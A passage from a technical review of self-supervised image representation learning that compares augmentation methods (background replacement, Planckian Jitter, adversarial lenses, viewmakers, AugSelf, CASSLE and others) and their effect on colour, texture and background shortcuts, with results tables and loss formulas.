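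All three augmentations work best when used sparingly. For grey backgrounds, a probability between 10 and 30 per cent generally worked best. The table shows results for the training methods BYOL and SwAV with random backgrounds, and for MoCo v2 with the extra negative. SwAV trains a network to predict which cluster another view of the same image belongs to. The misleading pictures come from ImageNet-9 and put each object on a background from a different class. The background gap is how much accuracy drops when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own.

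| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy with misleading backgrounds (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.7 → 69.5 | 67.0 → 82.2 | 11.1 → 3.8 |
| BYOL | 72.7 → 73.9 | 77.6 → 84.0 | 6.6 → 4.6 |
| SwAV | 72.2 → 73.4 | 69.0 → 74.4 | 10.9 → 9.3 |

These comparisons are fair because Ryali and colleagues retrained each baseline for the same number of epochs. The results also provide direct evidence that the networks relied less on backgrounds. Accuracy rose by 5 to 15 points on images with misleading backgrounds, but by less than two points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gain on ordinary photographs understates the change because their backgrounds usually help identify the object.

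SwAV got worse on one test, in which the researchers removed the object and filled the hole with background. A network that ignores backgrounds should do no better than guessing on these pictures, at about 11 per cent, but SwAV's accuracy rose from 15.8 to 17.6 per cent. MoCo v2's fell from 14.8 to 9.3 per cent.

Each part of the method contributes to the MoCo v2 result. In an experiment with more accurate cut-outs, from a detector trained on human labels, accuracy was 67.7 per cent with no background replacement, 68.3 with random backgrounds in the anchor only, 69.1 with random backgrounds in both views and 69.7 with the extra negative as well.

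Ryali and colleagues suggest that background replacement helps most when training compares images, because the background can then act as a shortcut for deciding which images belong together. Replacement didn't help networks trained with class labels or trained to predict rotation. This supports the shortcut explanation, because if replacement helped only by adding useful variety, it should have helped those networks too. Replacement also slightly increased shape bias in all three methods, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.5 points on Places-205, a scene recognition test in which the background is part of what the model must recognise.

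### Recolouring parts of a picture separately

Changing the hue of a whole picture preserves the relations between its colours. Mansfield, Afkanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, break these relations by varying the change smoothly across the picture. They generate a random map in which neighbouring points have similar values, then add it to the hue, saturation or brightness of each pixel. One side of a lawn might become bluer while the other becomes yellower. They use similar maps to stretch, rotate or shift parts of the picture.

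The researchers added each operation to SimCLR's usual augmentations, trained models on ImageNet, and tested the frozen representations on ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| Added operation | ImageNet (%) | iNaturalist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.56 | 38.73 |
| Local colour changes | 70.45 | 39.64 |
| Local rotation | 70.07 | 41.59 |
| Local shifts | 72.23 | 42.31 |

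Local recolouring made almost no difference on ImageNet and gained 0.9 points on iNaturalist. The largest gains, 1.7 and 3.6 points, came from local shifts, which distort shapes but don't change colours. The main result is therefore not evidence that the method weakens a colour shortcut. SimCLR's ordinary colour changes may have left little to gain from local recolouring, or the recolouring may have damaged useful colour patterns as well as unwanted ones. Measuring the colours of nearest neighbours could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only classification accuracy.

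Strength matters for local shifts too. With larger and less smooth shifts, ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.95 per cent, well below the result without local shifts. Applying the best shifts to every view instead of 80 per cent of views lowered accuracy from 72.23 to 69.29 per cent.

### Giving two views different textures

Blur weakens texture as a cue most when only one view is sharp. Standard training samples the blur for each view independently, so both views often end up with similar amounts. JointBlur, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues, first samples the ratio between the two blur widths, then samples widths that match it. By default, every ratio from 1:20 to 20:1 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. When both views are blurred, one blur is more than five times as wide as the other in about 46 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 per cent when the widths are independent.

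JointBlur raised linear accuracy on ImageNet by 0.70 points for SimCLR, 0.37 for MoCo v2 and 0.21 for SimSiam, a method without negatives. The original MoCo gained 2.27 points, but its published recipe doesn't include blur, so much of the gain may come from adding any blur at all. The baselines came from earlier papers and were not retrained, which makes gains of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret. Controlling the ratio of brightness in the same way raised the original MoCo's accuracy on a 100-class subset from 63.18 to 63.80 per cent. None of these tests measured reliance on texture or colour.

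Style transfer is a more drastic way to change texture. It could repaint one view of a cat with the local patterns of an unrelated picture, so the fur no longer matched the other view. But it carries over more than texture, so a strongly stylised view may no longer show the class clearly. Making texture unreliable also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn overall shape, as Doshi and colleagues' anagram tests of models trained on stylised images showed.

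Several of these designs have been tested with a ResNet-50 trained by MoCo v2, or a similar method, for 200 to 220 epochs. The baseline score is 67.5 per cent in the literature and 67.7 per cent in Ryali and colleagues' own run. Tian and colleagues' expanded recipe scored highest, at 70.1 per cent, followed by background replacement at 69.5 and JointBlur at 67.9. Of the three, only background replacement has direct evidence that it reduces reliance on the unwanted feature.

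### Altering only the easy pairs

Stronger augmentation can help with pairs that are too easy to match but ruin pairs that are already difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore apply it only to the easy pairs. They make the usual two views of every image, compute the cosine similarity of each positive pair, and select the most similar pairs. They then make another view of each selected image with RandAugment and cutout, and add a loss term that pulls this view towards an ordinary one.

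The selection covers only 128 of the 4,096 images in a SimCLR batch (about 3 per cent) and 16 of the 2,048 in a DINOv2 batch (0.8 per cent).

| Method and network | Usual training (%) | With altered easy pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| MoCo v3, small transformer | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| MoCo v3, medium transformer | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| DINOv2, large transformer | 82.6 | 83.1 |

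The DINOv2 result is the most reliable because it is an average over three runs of each version, and the 0.5-point gain is much larger than the variation between runs. It also shows that an extra augmentation can still help a strong method that includes masked prediction.

The method could weaken a colour shortcut if the easiest pairs were those whose colours the usual augmentation had changed little. But a pair can also be easy because both views clearly show the same dog. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish these cases, and the accuracy figures don't show which features the network stopped using. The method's advantage is that nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance.

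### Training a network to remove shortcuts

The adversarial lens from Minderer and colleagues also works without a list of shortcuts. The lens is a small network that changes each picture before the encoder receives it. The encoder learns to solve the self-supervised task, while the lens learns to make that task harder without changing the picture much. The lens minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - L(x_i)\rVert^2$$

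Here $x_i$ is a picture and $L(x_i)$ is the lens's version of it. In the simplest case, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the encoder's loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it trains the lens to make the encoder's task harder. The second term is the squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures, and the constant $\lambda$ controls how heavily changes are penalised. Removing a watermark suits this objective well because it changes few pixels but makes rotation much harder to predict.

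The lens worked well against planted shortcuts. On the CIFAR-10 pictures with an arrow, it raised accuracy from 17.8 to 76.8 per cent, close to the result from clean pictures. On pictures with a planted colour fringe, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 73.5 per cent.

Minderer and colleagues then compared the lens with the fast gradient sign method, using ordinary ImageNet photographs and four older self-supervised tasks. The fast gradient sign method makes a picture harder by changing each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

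| Training task | Usual training (%) | Fast gradient sign method (%) | Lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict rotation | 46.6 | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| Match views (exemplar) | 43.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Predict patch position | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Solve jigsaw puzzles | 37.2 | 39.3 | 40.9 |

A removed shortcut may be useful later, so the final representation joins the encoder's outputs for the original picture and the lens's version. The researchers doubled the length of the baseline representation to keep the comparison fair. The lens improved accuracy on all four tasks even when they used only the output for the lens's version.

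On the exemplar task, the lens changed colours across the whole picture, which suggests that average colour was an easy way to match the views. Training with the lens worked better without this task's usual greyscale conversion.

With SimCLR, the lens mostly reduced saturation and blurred fine detail, much like the augmentations SimCLR already uses. Linear accuracy on ImageNet stayed below the baseline of 68.9 per cent at every strength, but the network's shape bias rose from 28.9 to over 40 per cent. The average score on 19 other visual tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5 after fine-tuning. Most of that improvement came from tasks about the structure of a scene, where the average rose from 33.8 to 40.2. The average on natural photographs fell by about one point.

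Texture helps with many ImageNet classes, so a network that relies on it less may do worse on ImageNet and better elsewhere. The gains on structural tasks make it more plausible that the network got better at recognising shape, which the higher shape bias alone doesn't show.

### Can an augmentation help by destroying the class?

The InfoMin principle requires every view to keep the class information. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Dropout* that this is too strict for a model that will be used for many tasks, because a shortcut feature for one task can be what another task has to predict. They propose removing such a feature from only some views, not all, so that the network learns other features but still sees this one often enough to learn it too.

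They point out that common practice already works this way. If researchers wanted a network to ignore colour completely, they could turn every picture grey. Instead, they turn some views grey and change the hue of others, because colour helps with tasks such as identifying birds. Complete insensitivity to some augmentations would also make the representations useless. Brightening any picture enough times turns it white, so a network that ignored every brightness change would have to give all pictures the same representation.

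Tamkin and colleagues placed shapes, digits or letters over CIFAR-10 pictures and trained SimCLR on the combined images. The added features made the network worse at recognising the original objects. Removing an added feature from some of the views improved object recognition, and at some removal rates the network still learned the added feature well. This is direct evidence that an augmentation can reduce suppression without erasing the feature that causes it.

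They also tested a *viewmaker*, a network that learns to make views. Like the lens, it is trained to make the training task harder while the encoder is trained to solve it. It also takes random numbers as input, so it can alter the same picture differently each time. A limit on the total change prevents it from destroying the whole picture. It often scribbled over the digits or drew squares around the shapes, which made them hard to identify in some views but left them readable in others.

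| Training pictures | Object accuracy, usual views (%) | Object accuracy, viewmaker (%) | Added-feature accuracy, usual views (%) | Added-feature accuracy, viewmaker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 86.2 | 84.5 | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 58.8 | 69.3 | 86.7 | 94.3 |
| With letters | 74.8 | 71.9 | 94.1 | 96.9 |

On unmodified CIFAR-10, the usual augmentations worked better than the viewmaker, so its gains elsewhere don't come from better views in general. It helped most clearly with digits, raising accuracy for both the object and the digit. With letters, it improved letter recognition but made object recognition slightly worse.

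The viewmaker also did better on CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as hair colour and smiling. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.51 with the viewmaker and 0.33 with SimCLR's augmentations. SimCLR's augmentations are designed to disturb hair colour, among other features, but the viewmaker disturbed it too. The gap in scores may come from how often and how selectively the viewmaker did so.

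The same paper supports this explanation with a theoretical analysis of a simple linear network. When one feature is easy to match, the network learns it quickly and learning of the other features slows down. Adding noise to the easy feature makes the network learn the others faster. The analysis uses random noise, whereas the viewmaker tends either to hide a feature or to leave it recognisable, so the analysis explains the general effect better than the viewmaker's particular results.

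The InfoMin principle describes the best views for one known task, and these findings don't refute it. They do show that it is a poor guide when a model has to serve several tasks. For example, a network that must recognise both birds and colours may suppress the features it needs for birds if its views always preserve colour, but it may lose colour information if they always destroy it.

### Letting a network generate the views

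A network that generates views needs a training signal for what to preserve. Tian and colleagues tested this by training a generator to transform the three colour channels of each pixel. One transformed channel became the first view, and the other two became the second. In the version without labels, the generator was trained only to make the views share as little information as possible. Another version also used 5,000 labelled pictures to check that the class could still be predicted from each view.

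| How the views were made | Accuracy from red, green and blue (%) | Accuracy from brightness and colour channels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 81.5 | 86.6 |
| Generator without labels | 82.4 | 84.3 |
| Generator trained only to keep the class | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| Generator trained for both aims | 86.0 | 87.0 |

The generator without labels gave inconsistent results and usually removed too much shared information. Training it only to preserve the class was worse, because the views could still share a lot of irrelevant information. Training it both to reduce shared information and to preserve the class worked best, but the gain was 4.5 points when starting with red, green and blue channels and only 0.4 when starting with channels that already separated brightness from colour. A better choice of channels could therefore provide much of the benefit without a generator or labels.

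A modern image generator could make much larger changes. In principle, it could redraw a red car in blue, with a different texture and on a different street, while keeping the car. But it could also change the class, by turning a sparrow into a similar species or giving a cat the face of a dog. If it changed the class in 4 per cent of pairs, the term for mixed pairs in Zhang, Wang and Wang's bound on the classification loss would be 0.8, twice its value at 1 per cent.

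A generator can also leave a shortcut in place. If it was trained on photographs in which almost every lemon is yellow, it may produce yellow lemons in both views, and colour would remain a reliable cue. The views may look very different to a person and still share the feature researchers wanted to vary. Checking the generated images for changes of class would not detect this, so researchers would also need to measure how well colour or texture alone can match the pairs.

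## What is lost when colour or texture identifies the class?

Some classes differ mainly in colour or texture, and an augmentation that makes these cues unreliable also makes those classes harder to tell apart. Suppose there are four equally common flower species: red stars, yellow stars, red bells and yellow bells. A representation is *invariant* to colour if changing the colour leaves it unchanged, so a fully invariant representation gives a red star and a yellow star the same vector. A classifier can identify the shape from that vector but has to guess between two equally likely species. Its accuracy can't exceed 50 per cent, however many labelled flowers it trains on.

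SimCLR's usual recipe pushes towards this limit, since its largest hue shifts are more than enough to turn a red petal yellow.

### Why do trained models keep some colour?

Training only makes two views of the same photograph more similar to each other than to views of other photographs, and it never reaches perfect invariance. Some views also keep their original colours. Later tasks use the representation from before the projection head, which keeps more of the information that augmentation alters.

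Chen and colleagues checked this for colour by training small networks to tell coloured views from grey ones. The networks were right 99.3 per cent of the time using the representation and 97.4 per cent using the head's output. Always answering "coloured" would be right 80 per cent of the time. But the test only measures whether the networks can detect any colour in a view, and telling the four flowers apart requires knowing which colour it is.

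In a harder test, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in 30 ways and trained probes to identify the alteration, if any (*Substance or Style*, 2023). For SimCLR, a linear probe was right 88.2 per cent of the time before the head and 72.2 per cent after it. Most of SimCLR's extra errors involved hue, brightness and saturation. When the researchers shifted the hue by a fixed amount, the probe labelled 45 per cent of the pictures as unaltered. SimCLR evidently keeps some colour information, but less precisely than models trained with masking do.

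In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained small ResNets with SimSiam at several strengths of recolouring. As the recolouring got stronger, the representations shared less information with the pictures' colour histograms, and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on them fell for both flowers and food.

### An experiment on 4,271 plant species

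Plant species often differ in petal colour, leaf texture and vein pattern. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) tested which augmentations suit plant images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with SimCLR on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 species and measured nearest-neighbour accuracy on 42,710 other photographs. Every version used random crops and horizontal flips. *Jitter* randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, *posterisation* reduces the number of colour levels, and affine changes rotate, shift, scale or slant the picture.

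| Training | Alterations besides crops and flips | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | None | 3.70 |
| SimCLR | Jitter, greyscale, blur | 9.96 |
| SimCLR | Jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation | 9.70 |
| SimCLR | Jitter, posterisation, affine | 10.35 |
| SimCLR | Jitter, posterisation, affine, greyscale | 9.83 |
| SimCLR | Jitter, posterisation, affine, blur | 8.76 |
| With species labels | None | 10.61 |

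Accuracy is low throughout because the task is hard for a small network, though guessing would be right only 0.02 per cent of the time. Crops and flips alone gave by far the lowest accuracy, even though they preserve every colour, presumably because the network could still use colour as a shortcut. Too much alteration also lowers accuracy. Adding blur to the best set reduced it by 1.59 points, or about 680 test photographs, which fits the idea that fine leaf texture helps to identify species.

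The evidence against the other operations is weaker. Greyscale lowered accuracy by 0.52 points and solarisation by 0.26, or about 110 photographs. The study reports a single figure for each set and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

The bigger gap is that every successful set of augmentations includes jitter, but no version adds only jitter to crops and flips. The experiment can't show how much of the rise from 3.70 per cent came from jitter, or whether a gentler change of colour would have done better. The network trained with labels used only crops and flips, so it might have scored higher with the better augmentations, although Moummad and colleagues describe its result as an upper bound.

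They then trained a large vision transformer on about 1.1 million plant photographs with their adapted augmentations. Given one labelled example per species, it identified 77.4 per cent of pictures in a PlantNet test, against 35.6 per cent for the same design trained on ImageNet. The two models differed in training photographs as well as augmentations, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of augmentation.

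### Recolouring as a change of light

The colour of a photographed petal depends on the petal and on the light. A network that recognises flowers should ignore the light and keep the petal, but ordinary jitter disturbs both. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, replace it with changes that daylight and lamps could plausibly cause. Planck's law gives the spectrum of light from an ideal glowing body at temperature $T$:

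$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/kT\lambda}-1\right)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ is the speed of light and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The program draws a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, converts the spectrum into amounts of red, green and blue, and multiplies the picture's three channels by those amounts. It then changes brightness and contrast. Low temperatures make the picture more orange and high ones bluer. Red and yellow petals both change colour, but they still differ in how much green light they reflect.

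Zini and colleagues trained SimSiam on CIFAR-100 and tested linear classifiers on CIFAR-100 and on Flowers-102, a set of 102 flower categories. All images were 32 by 32 pixels.

| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 (%) | Flowers-102 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 36.5 |
| Usual jitter and greyscale | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| Usual jitter without greyscale | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.8 | 42.0 |
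| Planckian Jitter | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| Usual and Planckian networks combined | 63.5 | 51.7 |

Planckian Jitter gained 12.8 points on flowers over the usual recipe and lost 12.6 on CIFAR-100. Most of the gain on flowers doesn't depend on realistic light, since changing only brightness and contrast did nearly as well. Realistic light mattered more on CIFAR-100, where adding it scored 15.5 points higher than changing brightness and contrast alone. Changing only brightness and contrast did ten points worse there than changing nothing, which is odd, so I would not rely on small differences in this table.

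Training both networks and joining their representations into one vector twice as long gave the best results on both datasets. But it doubles the amount of training, and Zini and colleagues note that the two networks learn partly overlapping features.

The results changed with larger pictures. The next table shows results for networks trained on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, including a control that joins two networks trained the usual way from different starting weights.

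| Test | Usual (%) | Planckian (%) | Two usual networks (%) | Usual and Planckian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 54.5 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Fruit and vegetables (VegFru) | 67.6 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| Textures (T1K+) | 71.4 | 77.4 | 73.5 | 80.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 |

With full-size pictures of flowers, the usual recipe beat Planckian Jitter, probably because shape and texture are easier to see at this size and can identify most of the flowers without colour. When Zini and colleagues shrank the test pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy fell to 49.2 per cent for the usual network and 70.1 per cent for the Planckian one. When they instead turned the full-size pictures grey, the usual network lost only 3.2 points, while the Planckian network dropped from 89.0 to 21.4 per cent. The Planckian network had kept colour information but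 had also come to rely on it. Whether colour is necessary therefore depends on the pictures as well as the classes.

### Separate spaces for separate invariances

Instead of choosing one compromise, a network can learn some features that ignore colour and others that respond to it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, do this by giving one encoder several projection heads. Suppose the augmentations are recolouring and rotation. The program makes an anchor view and three other views of the same photograph:

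- one with a new recolouring and a new rotation
- one with the anchor's recolouring and a new rotation
- one with the anchor's rotation and a new recolouring

A general head pulls the anchor towards the view in which both colour and rotation changed. The colour head pulls it towards the view with the same recolouring and treats the other two as negatives, although they show the same object. The colour head therefore has to separate a red flower from its yellow copy in its output. The rotation head works the same way. All the heads share an encoder, which has to keep colour information for one head and also provide features that work without colour for another.

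Xiao and colleagues trained this system, based on MoCo, on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. With a colour head alone, linear accuracy on birds rose from 36.7 to 40.1 per cent, according to figures reproduced by Lee and colleagues. Accuracy from ten labelled examples per flower category rose only from 77.3 to 77.6 per cent, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed at 81.1 per cent. Adding a rotation head raised flower accuracy to 80.8 per cent but lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy to 79.2 per cent. Joining the heads' own features, instead of using the shared encoder's output, restored ImageNet-100 accuracy to 81.2 per cent.

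In a comparison that used recolouring, rotation and random textures, ordinary MoCo scored 39.5 per cent on iNaturalist, MoCo with several identical heads scored 43.4, and a version whose heads had separate invariances scored 45.9. More than half of the gain came from having more heads. Joining the texture head's features to the invariant ones raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 38.5 to 43.0 per cent but lowered it on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures from 48.0 to 44.1.

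A method that tries to keep colour can bring the original shortcut back, depending on how it chooses the views. When Xiao and colleagues left the anchor unaltered and recoloured only the other view, ImageNet-100 accuracy fell to 74.9 per cent because, they explain, the matching had become too easy.

*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) divides the network into a content branch and a style branch. Its main use is recognising weather from rain streaks, fog and reflections on a wet road, for which the scene behind them is incidental. Style transfer and changes to the image's spatial frequencies alter its appearance but keep its layout. The content branch learns to ignore these changes, and the style branch learns to predict hidden parts of its own representation of appearance. On weather classification, the style branch had an F1 score of 97 per cent, compared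 with 90 for the content branch and 91 for MoCo v3. The content branch reached 80 per cent on ImageNet. Even the content branch's features contained much information about the weather, so their invariance to appearance was again far from complete.

### Predicting or supplying the augmentation parameters

The program that alters the views has a record of every change, and training can use that record to preserve colour. AugSelf, the method of Lee and colleagues, adds a small network that receives the representations of both views and predicts how their alterations differed. If the program set the saturation change to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one view and 0.4 in the other, the correct answer is 0.3. With SimSiam as the base method, the loss is

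$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimSiam}} + \lambda \sum_{a} \big\lVert \phi_a(f(v_1), f(v_2)) - (\omega_1^{a} - \omega_2^{a}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is either cropping or colour, $\omega_1^a$ and $\omega_2^a$ are the settings used for the two views, and $\phi_a$ is the small network's prediction. The encoder can't make the last term small if it discards saturation. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term relative to the loss for matching the views.

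In small networks trained on STL10, predicting the colour settings raised linear accuracy on Flowers-102 from 59.2 to 71.1 per cent and on food photographs from 34.0 to 40.3 per cent. Accuracy on STL10 itself rose slightly, from 85.2 to 85.6 per cent. In a more direct test, a linear classifier had to identify which of six orders a picture's red, green and blue channels were in. It was correct 24.7 per cent of the time without AugSelf and 60.5 per cent with it, though neither network had trained on rearranged channels.

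Predicting colour settings is useful for flowers even without view matching. A network trained only on this task reached 54.4 per cent on Flowers-102, close to SimSiam's 59.2 per cent. On the ordinary objects in STL10, it reached 61.1 per cent, compared with SimSiam's 85.2 per cent.

Przewięźlikowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector*, give the augmentation settings to the projection head instead of training a network to predict them. Their method, CASSLE, describes each view's alterations with 14 numbers. Suppose the encoder records a petal's hue in one coordinate. If the head also receives the size of the hue shift, it can subtract the shift to recover the original hue, so that both views match. This works only if the encoder has kept the hue, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. The loss needs no extra term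 and no $\lambda$.

The table compares the two methods using ResNet-50s trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100.

| Method | Flowers (%) | Food (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Cars (%) | Aircraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 82.4 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 33.9 | 41.2 |
| With AugSelf | 85.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 | 37.4 | 39.5 |
| With CASSLE | 86.5 | 61.9 | 86.3 | 38.8 | 42.0 |

Performance on the ordinary tasks dropped little, except for AugSelf's on aircraft. CASSLE's lead over AugSelf didn't hold in every setting. AugSelf did slightly better on flowers with SimCLR and with a small vision transformer trained by MoCo v3. CASSLE's effect on robustness was also mixed. On ImageNet-100 pictures with simulated weather, it lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by about three points in frost and fog and raised it by about three in snow.

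Przewięźlikowski and colleagues checked that the head used the settings by giving it wrong ones, and the two views' similarity fell in 92 per cent of cases. They take this as evidence that the encoder keeps the altered features. Part of this argument is doubtful, because three of the 14 numbers record how much the alteration changed the picture's average red, green and blue, and these can reveal the original colours without the encoder. If the program multiplies brightness by 0.8 and average red falls by 0.1, average red must have been 0.5 originally. The head could match some views using this colour information. Without those three numbers, the method still reaches 84.5 per cent accuracy on flowers, about two points above plain MoCo v2.

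*Equivariance* is a stricter goal than keeping the settings recoverable. A representation is equivariant to hue if shifting the hue always moves it in the same predictable way:

$$f(t_\omega(x)) = T_\omega f(x)$$

Here $t_\omega$ alters the picture with settings $\omega$, and $T_\omega$ is the matching change to the vector. If the encoder stored hue as an angle, shifting the picture's hue by 30 degrees would turn that angle by 30 degrees, and red and yellow flowers would stay as far apart as before. Neither AugSelf nor CASSLE guarantees this, because both allow the information to take any form that the small network or the head can use.

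Both methods also bring back some of the grouping by colour that jitter was meant to prevent. In the papers' image retrieval examples, the nearest neighbours of a car were more often cars of the same colour. This helps someone looking for a red car, but not someone looking for other cars of the same model.

### Can a network learn the right invariances without labels?

Before choosing augmentations, a designer needs to know whether colour varies mainly between classes, as in the four flowers, or within them, as in cars. The cause of the variation also matters, because a network can be insensitive to lighting and still represent surface colour. Image resolution matters too, because it can affect whether shape is enough to identify the class.

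Unlabelled pictures don't show whether colour identifies the class. Suppose two botanists have the same pictures of four kinds of flower, and one wants to sort them by shape and the other by colour. A model that ignores colour would work just as well for the first botanist, but the second could only guess. Because the pictures are the same, no method that uses only the pictures can determine which sorting is wanted. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about rotation, writing that without labels they had "no way to know" whether to use it.

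Training can keep both kinds of feature and leave the choice between them until later. Rashtchian and colleagues trained a small network on frozen SimCLR representations to predict both the object's class and the alteration. It predicted the class correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, the same as a network trained on the class alone. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) attaches a colour histogram to a representation. The longer vector is much more sensitive to colour jitter, but a classifier that gives the histogram no weight makes the same predictions as before.

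Nearest-neighbour search has no such weights, so someone has to decide how much colour should count. A few labelled examples may be enough to decide this, since they can show which features separate the classes. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) takes another approach and adds an invariance after training. Its best loss made several self-supervised models more invariant while largely preserving the structure of their representations, but it failed on a supervised ResNet-50.

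A later step can remove colour from a representation, but if the encoder gives red and yellow stars the same vector, no later training on those vectors can separate them. When the later task is unknown, it is safer to train an encoder that keeps both colour and shape, then discard colour if the task turns out not to need it.

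## Can other training methods or more data replace augmentation design?

To design an augmentation, you need to know which features are unwanted. Researchers have tried remedies that require less of this knowledge, by changing the loss, the training pairs, the task or the amount of data. Many of these methods still use the standard augmentations, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that the augmentations are unnecessary.

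### Moving the representations to make matching harder

Robinson and colleagues, who proved that an encoder can minimise InfoNCE while suppressing a feature, proposed *implicit feature modification* to make suppression less likely. It leaves the pictures alone and changes the vectors that enter the loss. For each anchor, it moves the positive and the negatives a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the directions that raise the loss most. If $v$ is the anchor's vector, the positive moves straight away from it and every negative moves straight towards it:

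$$v^{+} \to v^{+} - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_k^{-} \to v_k^{-} + \varepsilon v$$

The anchor's vector has length 1, so this lowers the positive's dot product with the anchor by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by the same amount. The modified loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^{+}-\varepsilon)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp((s_k^{-}+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

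where $s^{+}$ and $s_k^{-}$ are the original similarities. Training minimises the average of this loss and ordinary InfoNCE. The intention is that the network will learn to match views with the features it already uses and also with others.

In the earlier dog and car example, the similarities were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss at a temperature of 0.1 was 0.008. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the similarities become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.055. The network therefore still has something to learn from a pair it could already match easily.

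Robinson and colleagues looked up the photograph closest to each moved vector to see which features the movement changed. When they moved a car's vector a short way from its anchor, the closest photograph showed a different car with a similar pose and colour. Moving it farther changed the pose and colour, and eventually the type of vehicle.

On Trifeature, the dataset of coloured and textured shapes, the method improved linear accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested, whereas changing only the temperature had improved some features at the expense of others. The gains on real images were smaller. MoCo v2's accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 80.4 to 81.1 per cent, averaged over five runs. On lung scans, the representations explained 61.5 per cent of the variation in a measure of breathing capacity, up from 56.6 per cent, but most other gains were slight.

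Robinson and colleagues also tested whether the network had stopped using pixel-level features. They altered pictures very slightly until a classifier assigned them to randomly chosen classes, then trained a new classifier to predict those classes. The labels looked wrong to people, so the new classifier had to rely on details that people don't notice. On unaltered pictures, its accuracy averaged 55.5 per cent with implicit feature modification and 56.7 per cent with SimCLR. When they instead trained on the altered pictures' true classes, implicit feature modification did better. The method seems to have added higher-level features without removing many pixel-level ones.

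The formula shows why this can't guarantee an end to suppression. It can be rewritten as

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_k e^{(s_k^{-}-s^{+})/\tau}\Big)$$

which is ordinary InfoNCE with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, or 7.4 times if $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the extra factor comes to add only a constant, $2\varepsilon/\tau$. The same encoders then minimise both losses, including encoders that suppress a feature. The benefit must therefore come from the limited number of negatives in real training, or from the path that training takes.

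### Negatives that keep the texture and lose the shape

Ordinary negatives come from other photographs, which usually differ from the anchor in colour and texture as well as content. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) add a negative made from the anchor's own photograph. They cut patches from random places and tile them into a new picture, so a dog on a lawn becomes a jumble of fur and grass. They also generated a texture picture from two of the photograph's patches. Both kinds of negative have much the same colours and textures as the positive, so a network needs to use shape to tell them apart.

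The new negative, with vector $z_{\text{ns}}$, adds the term $\exp(\alpha\, s(z, z_{\text{ns}})/\tau)$ to the denominator of InfoNCE. The constant $\alpha$ controls how heavily the loss penalises similarity to this negative. If $\alpha$ is 2, a similarity of 0.4 counts as 0.8.

Ge and colleagues first measured how an ordinary MoCo v2 model, trained on ImageNet, represents these pictures. Views of the same photograph had an average similarity of 0.94, and views of different photographs averaged almost exactly 0. A photograph's similarity averaged 0.35 to its own generated texture and 0.30 to its own shuffled patches, so it was much closer to its own texture than to a typical other photograph. Some of the patches were large enough to contain recognisable parts of an object, which could explain some of their similarity to the photograph, but this explanation applies less to the generated textures.

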